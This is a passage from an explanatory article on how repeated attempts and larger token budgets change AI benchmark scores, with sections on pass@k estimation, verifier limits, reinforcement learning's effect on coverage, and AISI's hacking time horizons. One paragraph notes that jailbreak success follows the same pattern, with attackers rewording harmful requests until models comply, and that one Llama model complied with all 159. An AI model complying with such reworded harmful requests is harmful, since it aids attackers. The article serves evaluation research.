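The two benchmarks look almost the same at ten attempts. After that, more compute keeps helping on the first but soon stops helping on the second.

Evaluators don't know p, so they generate N attempts at each task and count the correct ones, c. Putting c/N into the formula in place of p gives results that are too low on average. With 200 attempts at p = 0.02, this shortcut gives an average of about 80% for pass@100, when the true figure is 87%. The standard unbiased estimator instead uses the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one:

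pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The evaluator calculates this for each task and averages the results.

### Ten thousand attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to coverage, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of its attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Much weaker models gained even more in relative terms. The tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems when given 10,000 attempts at each. But repetition doesn't always help, since none of the eight Pythia models solved a single programming-contest problem in 10,000 attempts.

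Coverage in these experiments usually rose along a smooth curve, close to

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants. When coverage is high, the left side is nearly equal to the share of tasks still unsolved. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts cut that share in half.

This is surprisingly slow, because the chance of failure on any one task falls exponentially. At p = 0.02, every further 100 attempts divide it by more than seven. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the mix of tasks. The model soon solves the easy ones, leaving a tail of tasks with very small values of p. They proved that if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate follows a power law in k with exponent b for large k. They also proved the converse under mild assumptions.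 In the simplest case, where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which gives 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in jailbreaking, where an attacker rewords a harmful request until a model complies. The exception was a small Llama model that complied with all 159 requests within the attempts allowed, so there was no tail of hard requests to slow the rise in the success rate.

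One proposal is to forecast success at large k, the number of attempts, by using fewer attempts to estimate how p, the chance of success on a single attempt, varies across problems. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tested such forecasts by fitting a statistical model to 256 attempts per problem and predicting the results at 4,096, comparing five trained models with the base model they came from. The measured differences all fell within the predicted ranges, but the ranges were about ten times as wide as the differences, and the central prediction put the wrong model ahead in two of the five comparisons. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts and one that it solves once in 100,000 will both usually show no success in 256 attempts, but at 4,096 the chances of at least one success are 98% and 4%. Zero successes in 256 attempts therefore shows only that p is probably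 below about 1.2%, not that it is zero.

### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user needs to know which one. On the mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.4% by going from 100 attempts to 10,000. They then tried to select the correct answers by majority vote, with a learned scoring model, and with a combination of the two. With the method that gained most from the extra attempts, the share of problems answered correctly rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

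Majority voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the right answer 2% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

Best-of-n with a perfect checker has no such problem, and its success rate equals pass@k. A program that checks formal proofs comes close to this. Most checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. Let f be the chance that an attempt is wrong but passes the check. If the system returns the first answer that passes, that answer is right with probability

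p / (p + f)

however many attempts it took. The table shows the chance of returning a right answer when p = 0.02, with f = 0.01 for the flawed checker.

| Selection method | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 2% | 87% | 100% |
| Flawed checker | 2% | 63% | 67% |
| Majority vote, with a wrong answer at 10% | 2% | Under 2% | 0% |

With the flawed checker, the system also returns a wrong answer 32% of the time after 100 attempts.

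Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming exercises. They kept the programs that passed each exercise's original tests, then ran a much larger set of tests on them. In one exercise, the program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One model's solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but were wrong, and some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

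The harm from wrong answers can outweigh the benefit of right ones. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. In the example above, each attempt would be worth 0.02 − 4 × 0.01 = −0.02, so the best number would be zero. The models and exercises are now dated, but the ceiling applies to any checker that accepts some wrong answers.

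Checking also uses compute that could have gone into more attempts. Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BOSS*, gave a small Llama model 4,000 tokens per question to cover both attempts and checking. When the model compared its own candidate answers in pairs, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 60.3%, against 58.4% for a majority vote on the same candidates. So even a model judging its own answers can improve accuracy slightly.

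Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, tested how to divide a fixed budget. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 10,000 tokens for each of 15 hard coding tasks and varied the shares for writing programs, running them and reviewing the results. These are six of their nine divisions:

| Writing | Running | Reviewing | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 14 of 15 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 14 of 15 |
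| 40% | 20% | 40% | 12 of 15 |
| 33% | 34% | 33% | 10 of 15 |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 6 of 15 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 1 of 15 |

With only 15 tasks, differences of one or two mean little, but a fall from 14 to 1 is hard to attribute to chance. The fall doesn't show that review is nearly worthless, because the 1,000 tokens allotted to writing were probably often too few for a complete program. A single attempt took about 1,400 tokens on average.

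In another experiment on the same tasks, with 20,000 tokens each, best-of-n with a perfect checker solved 86.7%. A system that showed the model its failed tests and let it revise solved 100%. The gap is only two tasks, and the revising system used feedback from the same tests that scored it. Still, the result illustrates a limit of separate attempts, since even a perfect checker can only choose among answers the model has written. When given the error message, the model may write an answer it would hardly ever have produced otherwise.

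### Does training add ability or make success likelier?

Researchers have also used coverage to study how reinforcement learning changes a model. This training raises the success rate on single attempts. It could do so by teaching the model new methods or by making it more likely to use methods it already had.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning to their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points with 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the model more likely to solve problems it could already solve, but narrowed the range of problems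 it could solve.

To check whether the base models were guessing, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They also tested a model trained to imitate a stronger one, which is called distillation. Its coverage was higher than the base model's at every number of attempts tested. They took this to mean that new methods had to come from the stronger model.

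Wen and colleagues replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that pass@k is the wrong measure because it accepts a right answer reached by bad reasoning. They proposed a stricter version that also requires correct reasoning, and argued that reinforcement learning does promote such reasoning.

A different reply is that training keeps rewarding success on problems the model can already solve within a few attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that developers often make only eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the estimated p is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't improve coverage, but it can make the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, training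 from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number became unsolvable. The fall in total coverage had hidden these gains. When they trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that a model can learn something new even if its coverage falls. It is weaker evidence that the model gained an ability it had entirely lacked, because the base model may have had a small chance of solving a problem it failed 256 times.

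Yang then found that the token limit on each attempt can decide whether a base model overtakes its trained version. On the same 1,000 problems, one trained model stayed ahead of its base model with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With 16,000, the base model appeared to overtake it, but the difference could have been due to chance. With 32,000, the base model clearly overtook it. The lowest limit, a cap on serial compute, distorted this comparison of parallel compute because the base model writes longer answers. At that limit, 30.6% of its answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% of the trained model's.

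On 1,060 new competition problems with a 32,000-token limit, the base model overtook two small trained models after roughly 10 to 60 attempts. Yang found no statistically supported loss for two larger trained models. One of the small models was ProRL, whose team had argued that longer and more varied training extends what a model can solve.

The losses came from very few problems. Each small model failed every attempt at 33 of the 1,060 problems that the base model had solved at least once. Training worked unevenly: the base model solved each of two 2024 AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL, after training, succeeded in 105 of 128 attempts at one problem and in none at the other. On the problems they had lost, the trained models usually finished their responses normally and kept giving the same wrong answer.

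A theorem in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) helps reconcile these results. If training lowers the success rate among the hardest problems, the base model must eventually overtake the trained one; otherwise, the trained model can stay ahead. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, followed by reinforcement learning, raised both single-attempt accuracy and pass@256 above the base model's.

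So reinforcement learning mostly makes models more likely to solve problems they could already solve, sometimes lets them solve new ones, and leaves them unable to solve a few they could solve before. Coverage at one large k is a poor definition of capability because it ranks several of these base models above their trained versions, although the trained versions are far more useful to anyone who wants an answer in one attempt.

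### The monkey at the typewriter

*Large Language Monkeys* takes its title from the observation that a monkey hitting keys at random for long enough would eventually type any text. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the same is true of any model that gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. If any chance of success counted as capability, a random typist would be capable of proving every provable theorem.

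The possibility of producing a proof by random typing means little, because it would take so many attempts. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, so there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible texts of that length. Even if 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them were valid versions of the proof, a random typist would need about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ attempts to produce one. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10³⁶.

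A trained model is in a very different position because most of its tokens are sensible. For simplicity, the table assumes that every token has the same chance of keeping the proof on track and that output costs $12 per million tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 1,000 are | Average attempts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | 3 | 3 cents |
| 99% | 0.004% | 23,000 | $280 |
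| 90% | About 10⁻⁴⁶ | 6 × 10⁴⁵ | $7 × 10⁴³ |

The model produces the proof easily at 99.9%, needs more compute at 99%, and can't produce it on any feasible compute budget at 90%.

### Reliability, cost and the verifier

A defender of the revealing view would first propose reliability as a limit, since Harding and Sharadin's definition requires a model to succeed reliably. But this requirement is definite only once the number of attempts is fixed. If a single attempt must be reliable, the requirement rules out the random typist, but also the model that proves the theorem once in 23,000 tries for $280. If only the whole loop of attempts and checks must be reliable, it rules out nothing with a success rate p above zero, because enough attempts make success likely. An operator needs about 2.3/p attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, which is 114 when p = 0.02.

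An operator's budget limits that number. With $1,000 to spend on a 1,000-token answer at the same price, an operator can make about 83,000 attempts, which gives a 90% chance of success if p is at least 1 in 36,000. The model at 99% per token meets that threshold and the model at 90% doesn't. Even if tokens became a million times cheaper, the second model would still fall far short. Yue and colleagues answer the brute-force objection similarly, noting that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which people can afford.

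The compute required is a much less useful guide when answers are short. A program that tries every four-digit code will open a combination lock within 10,000 attempts, using very little compute. Its guesses would be the same for any lock, so it fails Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. An evaluator can guard against such cases by comparing the model with random guessing over the same number of attempts. If the model does no better, the success is due to the lock, which opens only for the right code.

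It therefore matters who supplies the verifier. When an evaluator scores pass@k with an answer key, the result shows what the model could achieve for someone who also has the key, which a user with an unsolved problem doesn't. In AISI's tests, models gained much more from extra submissions when the evaluator told them which were right. If the model does its own checking, or if the task comes with a checker that any user can run, coverage is a fair measure of what people can get from the model. If a human expert has to check the attempts, that can cost far more than generating them. At p = 0.02, 114 attempts of 1,000 tokens cost about $1.40, and an expert who charges $10 to read each one could add as much as $1,140.

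All three views can account for the verifier. It is an affordance on the resource view, a background condition on the revealing view, and part of the protocol on the curve view. On each view, an evaluator should count success by repeated attempts only up to the number of attempts that a realistic user has the resources to generate and check.

The number of attempts someone can test varies greatly between dangerous tasks. Someone attacking a computer network often finds out at once whether an attempt worked, so a success rate of one in 10,000 may be enough. Someone following a model's instructions for making a pathogen would need a laboratory, materials and perhaps weeks to discover that one set of instructions was wrong. The same pass@10,000 score is therefore much stronger evidence of usable capability in hacking than in biology, unless the model can also tell which of its instructions would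 work.

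## How far performance rises with the budget

An agent with a large budget can reason for longer and try again after a failure. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this improves results on seven benchmarks.

### One protocol, seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Each model attempted every task on five benchmarks ten times, five times with feedback on its submissions and five without. For two hacking benchmarks, the researchers reused AISI's results from an overlapping set of models, which included Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The models in those runs always received feedback.

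| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench (hard set) | Responds in medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| FrontierMath | Solves advanced mathematics problems with code | 12 | 10 million |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Works at a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixes real software | 100 | 30 million |
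| AISI's hacking exercises | Finds a hidden string in a vulnerable system | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

Besides raising the caps, McFadyen and colleagues used compaction and let models submit repeatedly. After a submission, they prompted the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. A run ended early if another model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. If the model was receiving feedback, the run also ended at the first fully correct answer. They deliberately kept these methods simple, so better software around the model might well improve performance on the same budget.

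One long run gives a score for every smaller budget too. For run i, let sᵢ be the best score it reaches and κᵢ the number of tokens it has used when it first reaches that score. Its curve is a single step:

Sᵢ(t) = 0 if t < κᵢ, and sᵢ if t ≥ κᵢ

The benchmark's curve is the average of these steps. If one of three runs succeeds after 1 million tokens, another after 4 million and the last never does, the average rises to 33% at 1 million tokens and to 67% at 4 million.

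To see whether a curve was still rising where the test stopped, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

slope at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from one doubling of the token budget by log10(2), about 0.3, gives the slope in points per tenfold increase. A model that scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million has a slope of about 10. A curve was counted as having reached a plateau if its slope was below 1.

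### Large gains and flat curves

McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate a "typical" budget for comparison, because 42 of the 61 published sources they checked gave no token limit. For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, they converted published limits on time or turns into tokens and measured the gain from the upper end of the resulting range. The last column of the table below shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

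| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

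Scores rose by about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and barely rose on the other three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, though not on the other two, the gain was small because the cap was only about a third higher than the 7.3 million-token maximum in published tests. Scores there rose nearly as fast per tenfold increase in tokens as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap. So were all ten models on the hacking exercises and three of the five on The Last Ones.

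AISI later reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. The starting point also explains this result, because most of the improvement comes before the 7.3 million and 16 million tokens at which McFadyen and colleagues began measuring. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens therefore misses a lot of improvement on both benchmarks, but there is very little left to gain on SWE-Bench Pro after 16 million.

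The FrontierMath result is the least certain. The test used only 12 problems, so each is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is between one and two problems. The newer models may also have seen these problems in training, because they come from the public part of the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they weren't.

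### Why runs stopped

A flat curve could mean that models used all their tokens without success, or that they stopped before using them. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 69% of runs ended with a correct answer and 31% ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. Only 0.3% reached the cap of 30 million tokens, so a higher cap could hardly have changed the score. On Terminal-Bench without feedback, by contrast, 34% of runs used all their tokens.

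The plateau on SWE-Bench Pro depends partly on the rule about repeated answers. Without that rule, a model might have kept repeating itself or eventually tried something new. McFadyen and colleagues therefore describe weak scaling as a property of their protocol, not as proof that the models had reached a limit.

Feedback helped most where it led models to keep searching. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, a smaller difference than on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded. On Terminal-Bench, however, models achieved 90% of the gain from resubmission within five submissions with feedback, compared with 14 without.

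Researchers can also test a plateau by splitting the budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that could use the whole budget with ten independent runs that could each use a tenth of it. They counted a task as solved by the ten runs if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | About 23,000 tokens |
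| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | About 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |

HealthBench has the flattest curve for a single run and the largest gain from splitting the budget across several runs. Its plateau therefore shows only that models don't benefit from continuing the same conversation, since more compute can still help when it goes to separate runs. On the three benchmarks where models use tools, a second run is worth starting only once each run can have millions of tokens.

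Part of the HealthBench gain may come from the scoring, though. A small model graded the responses, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a score of 0.38 or more as a success. When they checked the grades against two stronger models that agreed with each other, 17% were more than 0.2 too high and 18% were more than 0.2 too low. Picking the best of ten noisy scores favours responses that the grader happened to overrate, so their argument that such errors cancel out on average works for a mean score but not here. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, because the grader accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers in the same kind of check.

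### What newer models do with the tokens

A newer model could have a higher curve because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often the model solves those tasks, and efficiency is how many output tokens it uses when it succeeds.

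They then estimated how each measure changed with a model's release date. The table shows the estimated difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Hacking exercises | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
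| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on every benchmark, and reliability improved on all but one. The efficiency figures are harder to interpret because newer models also solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. On the 27 hacking exercises that every model could solve, the newest model used about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest, instead of 75%.

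Newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in budget on the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. This trend was weak or absent on the other three benchmarks. However, newer models benefited less from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

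Models seem to have begun benefiting from very large budgets only recently, at least in hacking. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests run with Irregular, an AI security company. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Until late 2025, extra budget had rarely changed results in such tests, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Models released from November 2025 onwards made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Both organisations used software that helped models manage long histories, so they couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models. Older models gained less with the same kind of software, which suggests that the models themselves had improved.

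### Time horizons at two budgets

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines a model's time horizon as the length of hacking task at which it would succeed 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI has timed experts on more than a third of its exercises and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve to the model's results to find the horizon. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

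AISI later also estimated horizons at a larger budget. For the most capable models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from roughly two hours to 14. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

The larger budget also makes progress look faster. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at the smaller budget were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them every 2.9 months (4.7 ÷ 1.6), though this figure is only illustrative because the 4.7-month estimate covers a somewhat longer period. Two governments could test the same models correctly with different token caps and disagree about how soon to expect a certain level of hacking ability.

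The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. When AISI described its exercises, the longest took a human 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. AISI said at the time that success rates without that cap were too high for it to calculate horizons. The 14-hour horizon therefore depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. A horizon of two hours also doesn't mean that a model fails every longer exercise.

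### Longer tasks take more tokens

Budgets affect time horizons so strongly because long tasks run out of tokens first. AISI compared the human time for 78 of its hacking exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks with the fewest tokens any tested agent had needed to solve each one. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

If a task takes a person twice as long, an agent needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Taken literally, these round numbers rise faster than that ratio allows, since an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The Last Ones, a task that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, is a firmer reference point. No model AISI tested finished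 it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. The data also include only tasks that some agent solved, so they can't show how many tokens an unsolved task would need, or whether any number would be enough.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that people often confuse two effects. An agent may need more tokens for a longer task simply because there is more to do, just as a year of human work costs more than a day of it even if the worker is no more skilled. Inference scaling in the narrower sense means using extra compute to succeed at a task the model would otherwise get wrong. Redwood Research expects a model's horizon to grow roughly in proportion to spending at first, then level off as each further gain takes much more compute, and it illustrates this with invented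 data.

Ord thinks the first part of the curve is even more favourable. In his reply to that essay, he estimated by eye that some models' horizons grow with at least the fifth power of compute, so doubling the compute would multiply the horizon by at least 32. AISI's figures cover a later part of the curve, where a 20-fold increase in budget raised the horizon only about sevenfold. By 50 million tokens, the best models therefore seem to have been getting less horizon per token than at smaller budgets, although they were still improving.

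The power law also helps explain why benchmark curves are often straight on a logarithmic axis. Suppose a benchmark's tasks take people between one minute and 1,000 minutes, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and a model solves each task as soon as it has enough tokens. If the tokens needed rise in proportion to human time, every tenfold increase in budget lets the model solve another third of the tasks. The curve is therefore a straight line, even though the result on each task jumps from failure to success.

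If the tasks instead range from one minute to 100,000 minutes, the same model's curve rises only 20 points per tenfold increase in the budget. The slope depends on the evaluator's choice of tasks as well as on the model, and the curve stops rising once the model has solved every task in the benchmark.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives a related warning about time horizons. An average over many tasks can't show whether agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task. Some analysts concluded that they do, because agents' failure rate per minute of human work seems to fall as tasks get longer. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task never changed.

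### Weeks of work and a few dollars

Many software benchmarks limit inference to about $1 to $10 per task, according to the research group Epoch AI. It built the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR to test models with much larger budgets. The model has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. It can run the original program, read the documentation and check its work against some of the tests. About a third of the tests are hidden, to catch programs that have merely memorised the visible answers. Epoch AI gives each attempt on its public leaderboard up to 10 billion tokens and seven days.

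Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The rebuilt program failed one of 2,001 tests, so strictly it didn't pass. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, the run cost between 37 cents and $3.14 per hour of human work. Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranked Opus 4.7 first, with 56% of tasks solved. The benchmark's creators, whom Clark (2026) quotes in *The bitter lesson for robotics; AIs complete week-long programming tasks*, estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%.

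These models may have seen the original programs in training. But Opus 4.7 and others succeeded on several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that they had apparently memorised, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the result. MirrorCode is good evidence that an agent with a large budget can do work that would take a person weeks, when it can keep checking its progress. It doesn't show that the same budget would help an agent that has no program to compare its work against.

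Extra spending may help less in defending a network than in attacking one. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested agents on 39 hacking challenges and on 31 questions about recorded attacks, which had to be answered by searching a company's security logs. They allowed most models $2.10 per task, then calculated what each model would have scored if its runs had stopped at 80 cents.

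| Model | Attack: gain above 80 cents | Defence: gain above 80 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 points | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |

On the hacking challenges, extra money paid for more exploration and more chances to recover from a false start. On the defensive questions, agents often spent it on more searches after missing the important evidence. DeepSeek v4 Flash's score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9% when Kassianik and colleagues doubled its defensive budget to $4.20.

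The contrast doesn't hold for GPT-5.5, which gained more on defence. It had already solved most of the hacking challenges for under 80 cents. The defensive questions were also public and old, and Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points from the questions alone, without the logs. A limit of 250 messages cut off 14 of DeepSeek v4 Flash's 93 runs at the higher budget, which may partly explain its plateau. The comparison suggests that the value of extra compute depends on the kind of work, but it is weak evidence that defenders in general can't benefit from larger budgets.

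### What the logarithmic axis hides

In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised success on the hacking exercises by about the same number of points. This gives a straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and Ord warns that such a line can hide an exponential rise in compute. In his essay for Forethought, he notes that running a model many times and keeping the best answer produces similar lines. A straight line therefore can't show whether a model uses its compute any better than repeated runs would.

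His example was o3's result on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person could do for $3. He estimated in January 2025 that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold each year, so a thousandfold gap would take about five years to close (4⁵ = 1,024).

The exponential growth matters less when the starting cost is tiny. An attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. Most of evaluators' expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

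Redwood Research's distinction also limits what Ord's warning covers. If ten times as many tokens let an agent complete tasks that take people ten times as long, the cost rises exponentially along the chart but the price per hour of human work stays the same. The warning applies fully when the extra tokens go into small improvements on tasks of the same length. Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that METR's time horizons might keep rising partly because of increased spending on inference, and that his concern was the exploding cost. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a single $100,000 query might achieve something that a $100 query can't, such as solving an open research problem. In that case, a high price would do little to reassure anyone worried about rare but important successes.

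Irregular measures cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, and rises again at very large ones, where failing runs continue without succeeding. AISI suggests looking for the lowest point in between when choosing a budget. That is sensible for a customer, but a model can often do much more with a budget well above that point. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every attempt used its whole budget, each success would take 40 million tokens at the smaller budget and 167 million at the larger, but the model would succeed six times as often at the larger.

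### Whether cheap runs predict expensive ones

Brown argues that longer reasoning, better scaffolds and teams of agents raise performance as inference compute grows, and he wants safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. The results on hacking, mathematics and MirrorCode support him. The plateaus on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro are poor evidence against him, because the models mostly stopped with tokens left and splitting the budget still improved results. Finding the same plateau under several protocols would be convincing, but few evaluators have tried that.

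An evaluator who is optimistic about the general trend still doesn't know how a particular model will perform at ten times the tested budget. AISI lists this as an open question and is developing methods to forecast it. If runs with small budgets were enough to predict performance at larger ones, evaluators could fit a line to results up to 5 million tokens and skip the larger runs.

Some comparisons between models hold at a larger budget. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, performed about as well on the hacking exercises as Claude Opus 4.6. The same was true at 50 million tokens, so the smaller budget would have been enough to compare those two models on those exercises.

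On The Last Ones, early results would have been misleading, because nothing in them indicated that GLM-5.2 would stall while Opus 4.6 continued. GLM-5.2 reached the seventh of the 32 steps with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the 11th, but then it stalled. AISI couldn't tell from the curve whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining such a long attack.

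Tasks that models solve only late in a run cause a similar problem. About 8% of AISI's hacking exercises need more than 10 million tokens, and if a run is stopped at that point, the result is the same failure as on an exercise the model could never solve. Partial credit helps somewhat, since an evaluator can watch a model advance through the steps of The Last Ones long before it finishes. For tasks marked only right or wrong, evaluators have to assume that harder tasks follow the same pattern as easier ones. Compute extrapolation makes that assumption riskier, because outsiders don't know the budget at which a model's training stops helping it.

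AISI's interim answer is a "minimum informative budget", the point at which a larger budget no longer lets the model complete new tasks. This is more useful than a forecast when performance levels off, but if performance is still rising, the evaluator has to decide what to report.

### A curve still rising at the cap

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of 71 hacking exercises with a cap of 50 million tokens, and its score at that cap is rising by 15 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If that trend continued, it would solve 55% with 500 million tokens.

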